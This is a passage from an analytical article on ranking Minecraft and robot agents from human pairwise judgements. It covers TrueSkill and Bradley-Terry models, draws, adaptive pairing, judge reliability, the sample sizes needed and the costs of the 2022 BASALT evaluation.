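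TrueSkill uses draws in a similar way through the draw margin. A draw pulls the two means towards each other and reduces both uncertainties. If the margin corresponds to a 10 percent chance of a draw between equal agents, a draw between two new agents leaves both means at 25 and cuts both uncertainties from 8.3 to 6.5. This is a bigger reduction than a win produces, because a win shows only which agent did better, while a draw under a narrow margin shows that the two agents are probably close together.

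The draw margin needs to match how often judges call draws. If they call a draw whenever both agents fail, draws will be common, and a narrow margin will make each one count too strongly as evidence that the agents are equal. A wider margin makes each draw count less.

Draws also do little to settle the order of two agents that are already close. In 2022, Milani and colleagues collected extra answers for the animal pen and village house tasks because so many of the first ones were draws, which they call uninformative. Those draws were of little use for finding a winner, but they did give TrueSkill evidence that most of the agents were about equally good at building.

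### Choosing the next pair

*RoboArena* picks the two policies for each comparison at random. This is simple and treats all policies alike, but it uses many comparisons on pairs whose order is already clear.

In their *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) planned to choose the pair with the greatest expected information gain and to stop once the ranking was reasonably stable. The 2022 site picked pairs on the same principle.

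The three invented agents show why this saves work. Judges have compared A with B only 20 times, and the order of those two is the main thing still unknown. In the Bradley-Terry model, one more comparison between A and B would add about three times as much information about their order as one between A and C, and more than 200 times as much as one between B and C.

In TrueSkill, a comparison is more informative when at least one agent has a large uncertainty, because there is more to learn about that agent, and when the two means are close, because a predictable result adds little information. For the same uncertainties, comparing agents with equal means reduces the variance (the square of the uncertainty) about five times as much, on average, as comparing a pair in which the favourite has a 98 percent chance of winning.

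The procedure therefore tests a new agent often at first and then mostly against its near neighbours in the ranking. Strong agents that mostly face other strong agents win about half their comparisons, as do weak agents that mostly face other weak ones. This adaptive pairing makes raw win rates a very poor measure of quality, so only the fitted ratings are worth publishing.

The procedure also uses fewer comparisons on large gaps than on small ones. It soon has enough evidence that an expert human beats every program and stops including the human in comparisons, so it measures the size of the human lead less precisely than the order of two similar programs. Organisers who want to know how far their agents are from human play should reserve some comparisons for measuring that gap.

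### Combining several tasks

The BASALT organisers ran TrueSkill separately for each of the four tasks because they expected agents to be good at some and bad at others. They then had to combine each agent's four ratings into one score for the prizes.

Averaging the raw ratings would let the task with the widest spread dominate. Shah and colleagues first planned to standardise the ratings within each task, by subtracting the mean of all the agents and dividing by the standard deviation. Every task would then have the same spread. For the competition itself they added a floor to the divisor:

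$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\max(s,\,1)}$$

Here $x$ is an agent's TrueSkill mean on the task, $\bar{x}$ is the average of these means over all agents, and $s$ is their standard deviation. An agent's final score is the average over the four tasks.

The floor matters when all the agents perform about equally, as they did on the village house in 2021. The published house scores have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the divisor was 1. The best team on houses, mina, scored 0.18, and KAIROS scored −0.06. This gap of 0.24 is about a third of the typical uncertainty of a single rating and could easily be noise.

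Dividing by 0.09 instead of 1 would have increased the gap to roughly 2.7. KAIROS's lead over the second-best team on waterfalls, which reflected better waterfalls, would also have been about 2.7. Without the floor, tiny differences between houses that nobody could tell apart would have offset the clearest result of the competition. KAIROS would have finished fourth overall instead of first, and the team obsidian would have won.

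Because of the floor, a task counts for less when the agents are close on it. In 2021 the house task hardly affected the final order. KAIROS came first entirely because of its waterfall score and was not the best all-round agent, since its other three scores added up to slightly less than zero.

The floor of 1 also depends on TrueSkill's scale. With the usual performance noise, an agent that is 1 point stronger wins about 57 percent of comparisons that don't end in a draw, so the floor keeps spreads smaller than roughly this from being magnified. That is sensible for TrueSkill, but the same floor would be much stricter in a Bradley-Terry ranking, where a gap of 1 means a 73 percent chance of winning.

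### What the models assume

Bradley-Terry, Elo and TrueSkill all describe an agent's ability by a single strength. That may be close enough for a narrow task, but it can mislead for a broad one. In 2021, for example, KAIROS made by far the best waterfalls but was below average at finding caves. Rating the tasks separately solved this problem between tasks but not within them. An agent may build well in a desert village and badly in a snowy one, so its rating will depend on how many villages of each kind are in the test.

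A single strength per agent also cannot represent cycles. For example, A might beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 70 percent of the time, because judges care most about a different feature in each pair, such as speed in one and looks in another. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three agents the same strength and predicts 50 percent for every pair. The agents then tie in the ranking, although each pair has a clear favourite.

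The 100 invented comparisons also contain a small cycle. A won one more comparison against B than the model predicts, B won one more than predicted against C, and C won one more than predicted against A. With so few comparisons, this could easily be chance. Comparing the fitted and actual results for each pair, as the table does, is useful because it reveals large cycles, which the final ranking does not show.

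TrueSkill also assumes that each comparison shows a new performance. BASALT's judges repeatedly watched the same ten recordings of each agent, but TrueSkill counts every answer as separate evidence, so it will underestimate the uncertainty about how an agent would do on new seeds.

Finally, the models assume that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. Using a shared set of seeds nearly satisfies this assumption. It clearly fails in *RoboArena*, where evaluators invent their own tasks in their own laboratories. If a task is so easy that both robots finish it, or so hard that neither can begin, the comparison provides little evidence about which is better. A robot that is good at one kind of task may also beat a generally better robot on that kind of task.

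### A model for tasks that differ

*RoboArena* replaces the single strength with a richer model. It supposes that tasks fall into groups that nobody has labelled, and that a policy wins when it solves a task and the other policy does not. For $T$ groups, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nu_t \; g(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big(1 - g(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big)$$

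The terms have the following meanings:

- $\theta_A$ is A's overall strength, and the final ranking sorts the policies by it.
- $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of group $t$. A higher value lowers every policy's chance of solving the task.
- $\psi_{A,t}$ is an offset for A in group $t$. It is positive if A does better on these tasks than its overall strength suggests.
- $\nu_t$ is the share of all comparisons that belong to group $t$.
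- $g(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)$ is A's chance of solving a task in group $t$, and the last bracket is B's chance of failing it.

The offsets account for agents that are unusually good at particular tasks. Suppose A is 1 unit stronger than B overall, but B has an offset of 2 for folding cloth. Ignoring draws, A wins 73 percent of comparisons without cloth and 27 percent of those with it. If a quarter of the tasks involve cloth, A wins 62 percent of all comparisons. If half of them do, A wins 50 percent, and a Bradley-Terry fit would rank the two as equal. The offsets are meant to keep the ranking from depending on how many evaluators happened to test cloth folding.

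The difficulty term accounts for tasks that are too easy or too hard. Without offsets, the same A and B might succeed 62 percent and 38 percent of the time on a task of medium difficulty. A alone then succeeds in 39 percent of comparisons and B alone in 14 percent. On a very easy task, where A succeeds 99.3 percent of the time and B 98.2 percent, those figures drop to 1.8 and 0.7 percent. The model should therefore predict very few clear wins on easy tasks.

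The expectation-maximisation algorithm fits all the terms jointly. It starts from a guess, works out how likely each comparison is to belong to each group, adjusts the strengths, difficulties and offsets accordingly, and repeats. Penalties keep the strengths and offsets small.

The first of this model's two problems is how it handles draws. *RoboArena* borrows Davidson's idea and makes the chance of a draw proportional to the square root of the product of the two policies' winning chances. On the very easy task, both policies nearly always succeed, so almost every comparison should be a draw, but with the algorithm's starting value for the draw setting, the formula gives a draw only 1.1 percent of the time. As printed, the chances of a win, a loss and a draw on this task add up to 3.5 percent instead of 100. Dividing each by their total would fix the sum, but the difficulty term would then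 cancel out and have no effect. The released software may handle this differently, but in the published formulas the difficulty term does not serve its purpose.

The second problem is a lack of information. The algorithm receives only the two policies compared and the result, not the task, such as closing a drawer or folding a towel. Two comparisons of the same pair with the same result therefore get the same group probabilities, whatever the tasks were. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so the data reduce to the win, loss and draw rates for each pair, which amount to 42 independent numbers. With the default of 60 groups, the model has around 550 quantities to estimate. Many different sets of groups would fit equally well, and which one the algorithm finds depends on the penalties and starting values.

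In *RoboArena*'s own test, the model ranked the policies more accurately than plain Bradley-Terry or Elo, so it may still be useful, but the improvement is hard to attribute to discovering real groups of tasks. A better-founded version would label the tasks or use the progress score from 0 to 100 that evaluators give each attempt. If both policies score 100, the task was easy, which a win or loss alone can't show. The paper's appendix describes a way to include these scores when fitting the model.

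### Why ratings from separate pools do not match

Like Thurstone's scale, a rating has no fixed zero. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 to every $\theta$ leaves all the differences, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Jangir and colleagues therefore set the average strength to zero. TrueSkill starts every agent at 25, but this only sets the middle of the group being rated, so a pool of very poor agents and a pool of excellent ones would both centre on about 25.

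Scores from different years of BASALT can't be compared directly, because each score measures the distance from the average of a different pool. KAIROS won in 2021 with a score of 0.67, and GoUp won in 2022 with 0.73, in a pool that included two expert humans and an agent acting at random. These scores don't show that GoUp was better. KAIROS also entered a new agent in 2022, which scored −0.36, but this doesn't show that it was worse than the old agent, because the two were never in the same pool.

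Both pools contained an agent called the baseline, but it was a different agent in each. The organisers built the 2022 baseline on VPT, a large model already trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. Two rankings can be connected only if the same agent takes part in both.

When it does, the calculation is simple. Suppose agent A beats a reference agent 75 percent of the time in one pool, or odds of 3 to 1. In another pool, agent D beats the same reference agent 60 percent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives odds of 2 to 1 in A's favour, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A would beat D about 67 percent of the time.

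This prediction depends on the judges in both pools answering the same question about the same tasks by similar standards. It also includes the errors of both measurements. A reference agent that loses every comparison doesn't help, because a 100 percent win rate against it shows that an agent is better but not by how much. Several reference agents spread over the whole range of ability work best, because every new agent will then have at least one close opponent.

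The 17 recorded players that Milani and colleagues published in BEDD are such a set. When judges compare a new agent with them, the players' established ratings will barely move, while the new agent's rating settles quickly. But each added agent changes the averages and spreads used to combine the tasks, so the old players' normalised scores would shift slightly. It is therefore safer to report how often a new agent is expected to beat a named player from the set than to report its score alone.

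## How reliable the judgements and rankings are

A ranking made from human comparisons can be unreliable in three ways. Judges may disagree about the same two recordings. New judges making new comparisons may put the agents in a different order. The recordings may also not be typical of how the agents play, so that even a ranking every judge accepts would change if the agents played in other worlds.

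The top and bottom of the 2022 BASALT ranking look likely to hold in a rerun, but the middle does not. The organisers published nothing on whether judges agreed with each other, although their released data could probably be used to check. Ten seeds per task are enough to establish that large gaps between agents would also appear in other worlds, but too few to establish this for small gaps.

### Agreement between judges

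Agreement can be measured by showing several people the same pair of recordings and counting how often they give the same answer. The two BASALT retrospectives and BEDD don't report this figure, and there seems to be no published reanalysis of the released comparisons that does. The nearest figure comes from *BrowserArena*, where the majority of new judges matched the original participant on 63 percent of 25 pairs.

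BEDD's released answers could probably be used to estimate how often judges agree. Its 17 players form 136 pairs, so if all of them attempted four tasks on ten seeds, there were 5,440 possible pairs of recordings. The site collected only 3,049 answers, so most pairs of recordings had one answer or none. Picking pairs at random would still have given nearly 600 of them two or more answers, and there are probably more because the site favoured informative pairs. These repeats should be easy to find, since each released answer identifies the two videos. Many will involve closely matched agents, which are the hardest to judge, so agreement on them would probably be lower than on a typical pair.

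A raw percentage would also need correcting for chance, because draws are so common. In 2021, 80 percent of answers were draws. If the rest were split evenly between left and right, two judges who never looked at the videos but answered in these proportions would agree 66 percent of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2$). In 2022, with 37 percent draws overall, they would agree 34 percent of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

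$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Judges who agreed on 80 percent of pairs would have a kappa of about 0.4 in 2021 and 0.7 in 2022, so the same raw agreement would be much better evidence of reliability in 2022.

Judges may disagree because they are guessing or because they value different things. If ten judges split evenly over two village houses, they may all be guessing because the houses are equally good, or half may care most about matching the village and half about a sound roof. The rating model treats both cases alike. Showing each judge the same pair again a week later would help to tell the cases apart, since people who guess often change their answer and people with a settled preference mostly repeat it. The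 organisers do not describe doing this. The difference matters because adding judges averages out guesses, but if tastes differ, the result still depends on who was recruited. Even high agreement would not prove the judges right, since they may all miss the same thing.

### What a rerun would change

In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues said they could not promise that a new evaluation would recreate the exact scores, because different people give different answers, but they expected similar results if there were enough comparisons. The retrospectives don't report a second evaluation in either year, so readers have to infer the rankings' stability from the scores.

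| Place | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First team | KAIROS 0.67 | GoUp 0.73 |
| Second team | obsidian 0.61 | UniTeam 0.13 |
| Third team | NotYourRL 0.55 | voggite 0.06 |
| Fourth team | mina 0.05 | JustATry −0.15 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Expert humans | none | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| Random agent | none | −1.35 |

These are historical results for agents built in 2021 and 2022, and the two columns are on different scales.

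In 2021 the top three teams were only 0.12 apart. Shah and colleagues wrote that a rerun might plausibly put them in a different order, but they saw a large difference between these three and all the other teams. That difference is not certain either, given their own figures. They give the typical uncertainty of an agent's rating on one task as 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, an agent's average rating has an uncertainty of roughly $0.7/\sqrt{4} = 0.35$, and the difference between two averages has an uncertainty of about 0.5. NotYourRL, in third place, led mina, in fourth, by 0.50. This is about one standard error, which leaves roughly one chance in six that mina was really better.

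The figure of 0.7 may partly result from TrueSkill's settings. TrueSkill adds a little uncertainty to an agent's score before each comparison. With the usual settings and 80 percent draws, this keeps the agent's total uncertainty from falling below about 0.72, however many comparisons judges make. Shah and colleagues do not state their settings in the retrospective. If they kept this feature, the comparisons may contain better evidence about the agents' order than 0.7 suggests, and a fit that weights all comparisons equally would recover it.

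The 2021 competition also had a public leaderboard, whose order was completely different from that of the final ranking. The leaderboard rested on too few comparisons to be a fair rerun. But it was the only ranking teams had during the contest, and Shah and colleagues list the lack of good intermediate feedback among the likely reasons few people took part.

The top and bottom of the 2022 ranking look much more secure. Milani and colleagues rated each task from separate recordings and separate answers, so the tasks are a rough check on one another. Both human players beat every team on all four tasks, and the random agent always came last. No human score was below 1.94, while the highest team score was GoUp's 1.21 on waterfalls. GoUp led the other teams on waterfalls, pens and houses, and UniTeam beat it on caves.

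Below the top three, the order varies with the task. The team Miner007 was third of the eleven teams on animal pens and last on houses. Its agent may really have been better at pens, but its two scores differ by only 0.40, and the average scores of the eight teams from fourth to eleventh place are within 0.23 of one another. A rerun could easily reorder those eight teams, though it would very probably leave the humans first and the random agent last.

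### Draws and the number of comparisons

A draw takes a judge's time without showing which agent is better. According to the 2022 retrospective, 80 percent of comparisons in 2021 were draws. At that rate, a thousand comparisons produce only 200 decisive answers, in which the judge chose one agent over the other. In 2022, draws made up 28 to 44 percent of answers, depending on the task. Of the 3,049 answers that year, 1,135 were draws and 1,914 were decisive.

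How many decisive comparisons does it take to detect a difference? Suppose agent A would win a share $p$ of them against agent B, and someone wants to tell this from an even split. A common standard is a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power. Such a test wrongly reports a difference between equal agents 5 percent of the time, and detects a real difference of the assumed size 80 percent of the time. The number needed is approximately

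$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For $p = 0.6$, the top of the fraction is 1.392 and the bottom is 0.1, which gives 194 decisive comparisons. If four out of five answers are draws, judges must make five times as many comparisons, or 970.

| A's share of decisive comparisons | Decisive comparisons needed | Total at 37% draws | Total at 80% draws |
|---|---|---|---|
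| 55% | 783 | about 1,250 | about 3,900 |
| 60% | 194 | about 310 | 970 |
| 70% | 47 | about 75 | 235 |

Halving the difference between two agents from 10 points to 5 roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart. A small set of comparisons can therefore be enough to separate a good agent from a poor one but not to rank two good ones.

BASALT had far fewer than 194 decisive comparisons for each pair of agents. The 2022 answers average fewer than six per pair on each task, including draws. The rating model partly compensates by using comparisons with other opponents. Each player had about 90 answers per task, of which about 56 were decisive. In a Bradley-Terry model with evenly matched opponents, the difference between two players then has a standard error of about 0.38. A 60 percent chance of winning corresponds to a difference of 0.41, barely more than one standard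 error, so the organisers had little chance of detecting such a gap on a single task. Over four tasks the standard error falls to about 0.19, which would be just small enough to detect the gap if one agent was better by the same amount on all of them.

Judges called fewer draws in 2022 than in 2021, which made their time more productive. Better agents, different judges and the added reference players could each explain the drop. Milani and colleagues found that all the 2022 solutions could get around the world and differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherent their actions were, which supports the first explanation. The 2021 agents were also nearly level at building houses, so even careful judges would have had reason to call draws on that task. Having the Mechanical Turk workers compare some of the 2021 recordings would test whether they were more willing to pick a winner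 than the 2021 contractors. Recomputing the 2022 draw rate without the human players and the random agent would be easier, and would show how much of the drop came from adding them.

Researchers also disagree about what a draw means. The mathematical paper *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) objects that leaving draws out ignores the natural idea that many draws between two players suggest they are about equally strong.

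*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on votes from three arenas, websites where users vote between two language models' answers. Draws made up 30 to 40 percent of the votes. The researchers predicted each vote from the ratings so far, then updated the ratings. They repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws. Skipping those updates made predictions slightly more accurate, by about 3 percent in relative terms for Elo and 0.5 percent for TrueSkill, even though the predicted votes still included draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no such difference.

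Draws in these arenas depended more on the question than on the models. They were 37 percent more likely on questions that GPT-4.1, a language model, rated very easy, while the gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often they occurred. In BASALT, the harder building tasks had the most draws, presumably because two failed attempts can also be hard to tell apart.

The arena result may not carry over fully to BASALT, because arena users bring their own questions, while every BASALT agent attempted the same tasks on the same seeds. Within one BASALT task, two agents that draw unusually often probably are similar. Someone could test this with the released answers by comparing each pair's draw rate with the gap between the two agents' ratings.

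### Many judgements of the same ten seeds

The sample-size calculation assumes that every comparison is independent evidence, but judgements of the same recordings are not independent. If agent A falls into a ravine in one recording, every judge who watches it will mark A down for the same accident.

In an extreme case, all judges agree about every pair of recordings. Agent A would beat agent B on 60 percent of all possible seeds, but the organisers record only ten seeds and collect 970 decisive answers, 97 for each. Treating the answers as independent gives A's win rate a standard error of $\sqrt{0.24/970}$, or 1.6 percentage points. Because the judges always agree, there are only ten independent results, and the correct standard error is $\sqrt{0.24/10}$, or 15 points, about ten times as large.

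Real judges disagree to some extent, so a second opinion on the same pair does add something. A standard formula from survey statistics measures how much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $m$ is the number of answers per seed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers about the same seed. The effective number $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3, a made-up value, since nobody has published one for BASALT. Then 194 answers on ten seeds are as informative as about 30 independent ones. Adding judges on the same ten seeds helps less and less, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $10/0.3$, or about 33. With 126 seeds and two judges for each, the 252 answers would be as informative as the required 194 independent ones.

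Ten seeds can still be enough to detect a large difference between two agents. If each seed counts as one contest, the test is how often equal agents would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. Equal agents would split ten seeds eight to two or more unevenly 11 percent of the time, so winning eight does not pass the usual 5 percent test, but winning nine does. An agent that is better on 95 percent of all seeds, as an expert human may well be against a program, would win at least nine of ten about 91 percent of the time. An agent that is better on 60 percent of seeds would do so only 5 percent of the time, and adding judges would not raise that figure.

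Individual judges cause a similar problem. According to Milani and colleagues, the most active worker of 2022 gave about a tenth of all the answers, so any peculiarity in that person's taste can affect some 300 answers. Recordings are also reused. The same recording of agent A is compared with B and then with C, so one bad recording can lower A's standing against every other agent.

Resampling whole seeds would give a better estimate of the uncertainty. Each resample would draw ten seeds at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, keep all the answers for each seed drawn, and refit the ranking. Over many resamples, the variation between the rankings would include the effect of which worlds happened to be used. A simpler check, leaving out one seed at a time, would show whether any team's place depends on a single recording.

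### Reliability coefficients and adaptive pairing

Education researchers have studied the same statistical problem with pupils' work. In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners compare two essays at a time and say which is better, and a model such as Bradley-Terry turns their answers into a scale. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies identify two widely used estimates of reliability, both of which could be computed from BASALT's data.

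To measure split-halves reliability, researchers randomly divide the judges into two groups, make a separate scale from each group's answers and correlate the two scales. BASALT's 65 workers would form two groups of about 32. A high correlation would suggest that new judges watching the same recordings would give a similar ranking. It would not show whether the ranking would hold in new worlds, because both groups watched the same attempts. Splitting the answers by seed instead, with five seeds in each half, would come closer to testing that.

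Scale separation reliability is the share of the spread in the ratings that is not measurement error:

$$R = \frac{V - E}{V}$$

$V$ is the variance of the estimated ratings, and $E$ is the average of their squared standard errors. The coefficient $R$ depends heavily on which players are included. If every average score on the 2022 leaderboard had a squared standard error of 0.05 (again a made-up figure), $R$ would be about 0.95 for all fifteen players but about 0.5 for the eleven teams alone. The human players and the random agent are so far from the rest that they account for most of the spread, while the order of the teams remains doubtful. To judge how reliably the teams are ranked, it is better to calculate $R$ for the teams alone.

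Adaptive pairing can inflate the coefficient further. Like the BASALT organisers, education researchers ranking essays use it because comparing items of similar quality yields more information per judgement. Bramley simulated the method for a 2015 report, *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, and concluded that adaptivity had inflated the published reliability figures. The report notes repeated claims that the method is very reliable, often more so than conventional marking.

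In a small invented example of how this can happen, four agents are equally good and judges decide every comparison by tossing a coin. Each agent has two comparisons, and the ratings are set so that each winner's rating is as close as possible to 1 point above the loser's. If the organisers fix all the pairs in advance, the ratings have an average variance of 0.31. This equals the error variance, so the coefficient is correctly zero.

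If the second round pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, an agent that won by luck faces another lucky winner. Beating an opponent that is already rated highly then raises its rating further. The average variance rises to 0.41, but the calculated error variance is still 0.31 because the formula doesn't account for how the pairs were chosen. The coefficient becomes $(0.41 - 0.31)/0.41$, or about 0.23 with unrounded figures, even though every result was random.

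Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested adaptive and non-adaptive pairing with real judges, using English essays from the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. They measured how much adaptive pairing inflated the reliability coefficient by using a subset of essays in which judges compared every essay with every other.

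*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that this criticism led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive, and that No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The same paper warns that adaptive pairing can greatly increase bias in the estimated strengths themselves, and that the usual penalties on extreme values do not remove this bias. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute from the perspective of the software team behind the original adaptive method, which developed a modified algorithm in response.

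BASALT also paired its agents adaptively, but the organisers published no reliability coefficient that this finding would call into question. Anyone who reanalyses the data would probably get a scale separation coefficient that is too high. Split halves might not fully avoid the problem, because the site used everyone's earlier answers to choose the pairs for both halves. Future organisers could choose some pairs at random instead of adaptively, and use those only to check the ranking.

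### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Even a large number of comparisons may leave the top of a ranking undecided. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the result.

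On Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing language models, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. Both votes recorded losses by the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it overtook the first-placed model, another version of GPT-4. Such upsets have a large effect because, in the Bradley-Terry model, losing a comparison that an agent had a 95 percent chance of winning lowers its rating nearly twice as much as losing an even one.

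Removing exactly those two votes is a worst case that would not happen by accident, so it does not predict what a rerun would do. But it shows that the two models were practically level, so their order meant very little. Poor voting need not be the cause, since Huang and colleagues could also change the top of a ranking of basketball teams by removing 17 of 109,892 games.

The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions judged by experts, was much more robust. The researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 human judgements, or 2.7 percent, to change the leader. They suggest that the expert judges and better questions made the ranking harder to change. But MT-bench also had only six models, and a clear leader is harder to overturn whoever the judges are, so the comparison does not show how much the experts contributed.

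Careless votes can change lower ranks as well as the top place. Huang and colleagues describe a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10 percent of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. The BASALT organisers discarded about 12 percent of their answers as low quality. If those answers were close to random, leaving them in could have changed the order of the closely matched teams in the middle of the 2022 leaderboard.

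BEDD is about the same size as the MT-bench data, and Huang and colleagues report that their check takes under three minutes on a laptop for some 50,000 votes. GoUp would probably keep its lead if a few answers were removed, but the order of the teams below third place would probably change. Huang and colleagues also recommend asking judges how confident they are. The BASALT form didn't record confidence, so a judge who slightly preferred one waterfall and a judge who had watched the other agent stand still for five minutes would both give the same answer, "Left Player".

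## What the judgements cost

The organisers of the 2022 BASALT competition spent $14,849.16 on human comparisons, slightly more than the $14,000 they gave the three winning teams. Milani and colleagues published enough of the accounts for readers to work out what a similar evaluation would cost.

### The price of one answer

The organisers expected each answer to take 15 minutes and wanted to pay 15 dollars an hour, so they offered 3.75 dollars per answer. Workers took 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned about 43.95 dollars an hour. The datasheet published with BEDD still gives the rate as approximately 15 dollars an hour. Dividing the total spending by that rate gives an estimate of 990 hours of judging, but the valid answers took about 274.

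The total comes to about 4.87 dollars for each of the 3,049 valid answers. At 3.75 dollars each, payment for those answers comes to 11,433.75 dollars. The accounts do not itemise the remaining 3,415.41 dollars. Some of it went on bonuses for workers who helped find faults in the form, and the rest presumably covered Mechanical Turk's fees and payment for some of the 417 discarded answers.

Draws raise the cost of each decisive answer, meaning one that names a winner. Only 1,914 of the valid answers were decisive, at about $7.76 each. If 80 percent of the answers had been draws, as in 2021, each decisive answer would have cost about $24.

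| Task | Valid answers | Average time per answer | Dollars per decisive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 722 | 300 s | 6.75 |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 296 s | 7.04 |
| Build an animal pen | 914 | 320 s | 8.73 |
| Build a village house | 731 | 375 s | 8.66 |

The times in the table average 5.39 minutes across all valid answers, slightly more than the 5.12 minutes used to calculate the hourly pay. The lower figure may include the discarded answers. If so, workers spent an average of just over three minutes on each discarded answer, which would be consistent with carelessness.

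Milani and colleagues also report standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, of 255 to 315 seconds for each task's judging time. These are almost certainly standard deviations, which measure how much single answers vary. A standard error of 271 seconds over 722 cave answers would imply a standard deviation of $271 \times \sqrt{722}$ seconds, or about two hours, for a job that took five minutes on average. If 271 seconds is the standard deviation, the standard error is only about 10 seconds. The 79-second difference between houses and waterfalls is then about five times its own standard error, so judging houses probably did take longer.

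Such a large spread also means that a minority of answers took much longer than average, perhaps because some workers left the page open during a break. A typical answer was probably quicker than the average. Paying per answer encourages workers to be quick, because one who finishes in three minutes earns $75 an hour and one who takes the full 15 minutes earns $15 an hour.

### Six minutes for two houses

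The house task allowed agents up to 12 minutes, but judges took an average of 6 minutes and 15 seconds to complete a house comparison. In that time they also answered eight detailed questions, made an overall choice and wrote a reason averaging 37 words. Typing the reason would take most people about a minute, which leaves at most about five minutes for watching the videos.

At normal speed, a judge would need 24 minutes to watch two 12-minute recordings one after the other, or 12 minutes to watch them side by side. But agents could end their attempts early, so many recordings may have been much shorter than the 12-minute limit. The often-quoted average of 391 seconds for a house is the length of the human demonstrations, not of the recordings that judges compared.

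A video's length also depends on its playback speed. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so a full 12-minute attempt at building a house has 14,400 steps. A video with one frame per step lasts 12 minutes at 20 frames a second but 8 minutes at 30. Milani and colleagues report neither the lengths of the judged videos nor their playback speed, so it is impossible to tell from the averages whether judges watched the videos in full.

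The judging times give some reason to doubt that judges watched every video in full. Judges spent only 27 percent longer on houses than on waterfalls, although the time limit for houses was 2.4 times as long. They also spent about as long on caves as on waterfalls, despite the shorter limit for caves. Judges may have skipped ahead once they thought they knew the answer. This is reasonable if one player has stood still for a minute, but a judge who skips to the finished house cannot see whether the agent damaged a farm on the way. The released answers identify both videos, so someone could compare the videos' lengths with the time spent on each answer.

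### How the cost grows

With $k$ agents there are $k(k-1)/2$ possible pairs. In 2022 there were 136 pairs, which makes 544 combinations of pair and task across the four tasks. Each combination received 5.6 answers on average. Collecting one answer for each combination would have cost about 2,650 dollars, and collecting one for each combination on each of the ten seeds would have cost about 26,500 dollars.

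The costs rise much further if every pair needs its own reliable result. Detecting a 60 percent chance of winning takes about 310 answers at the 2022 draw rate, which would cost roughly 1,500 dollars for one pair on one task. The total for all 544 combinations of pair and task would exceed 800,000 dollars.

A ranking does not require comparing every pair of agents, because the rating model combines evidence from different opponents. If each of $k$ agents takes part in $n$ comparisons per task, the total per task is $kn/2$, since every comparison involves two agents. If $n$ stays fixed, going from 17 to 34 agents doubles the number of comparisons, although the number of pairs rises from 136 to 561.

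Adaptive pairing should reduce the cost further by avoiding comparisons with an obvious result. Of the 136 pairs, 45 include a human player or the random agent. If the site had chosen pairs uniformly, about a third of the answers would have gone to these pairs, at a cost of roughly 4,900 dollars. Most of those results were easy to predict, so the site could have spent much of that money on closer contests.

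The published counts suggest that adaptive pairing did not consistently avoid predictable comparisons. For one analysis, Milani and colleagues selected the two human players, the top two teams, the baseline and the random agent. Of the 15 pairs these six players make, 12 include a human player or the random agent. Uniform pairing would have given the 15 pairs about 336 answers, but they received 394. This may be because predictable results reveal little about how far ahead a player is, so scores at the ends of the ranking stay uncertain. A site that tries to reduce uncertainty may then keep choosing those players. Nobody can say how much money adaptive pairing saved in 2022, if any, without a simulation or a second set of answers collected with random pairing.

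### Adding one agent to the published pool

Reusing old answers offers a clearer saving. Adding an eighteenth player to the 2022 ranking, with about 90 comparisons per task that all include the new player, would take 360 answers and cost about 1,750 dollars at the 2022 price. Re-evaluating all 18 players with as many comparisons per player would take 3,240 answers and cost about 15,800 dollars, nine times as much.

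The factor of nine is half the number of players. In a full evaluation, every comparison provides evidence about two players who both need rating, but when 17 of the 18 already have ratings, only the new player needs one. Reusing a published pool therefore saves a researcher more when the pool is larger.

Because setting up human evaluations takes time, Milani and colleagues also released their judging website, which lets researchers add and remove agents. A researcher who uses it still has to record the new agent and recruit judges, but does not have to build the forms or the database.

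The new judges may have different standards from the original ones. If they care more about appearance, for example, an agent that builds attractive houses will rank higher than it would have with the original judges. A researcher could check for this by having the new judges repeat some of the old comparisons. Repeating fifty per task would add about $970, and the total would still be far below the cost of starting again.

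### Delay

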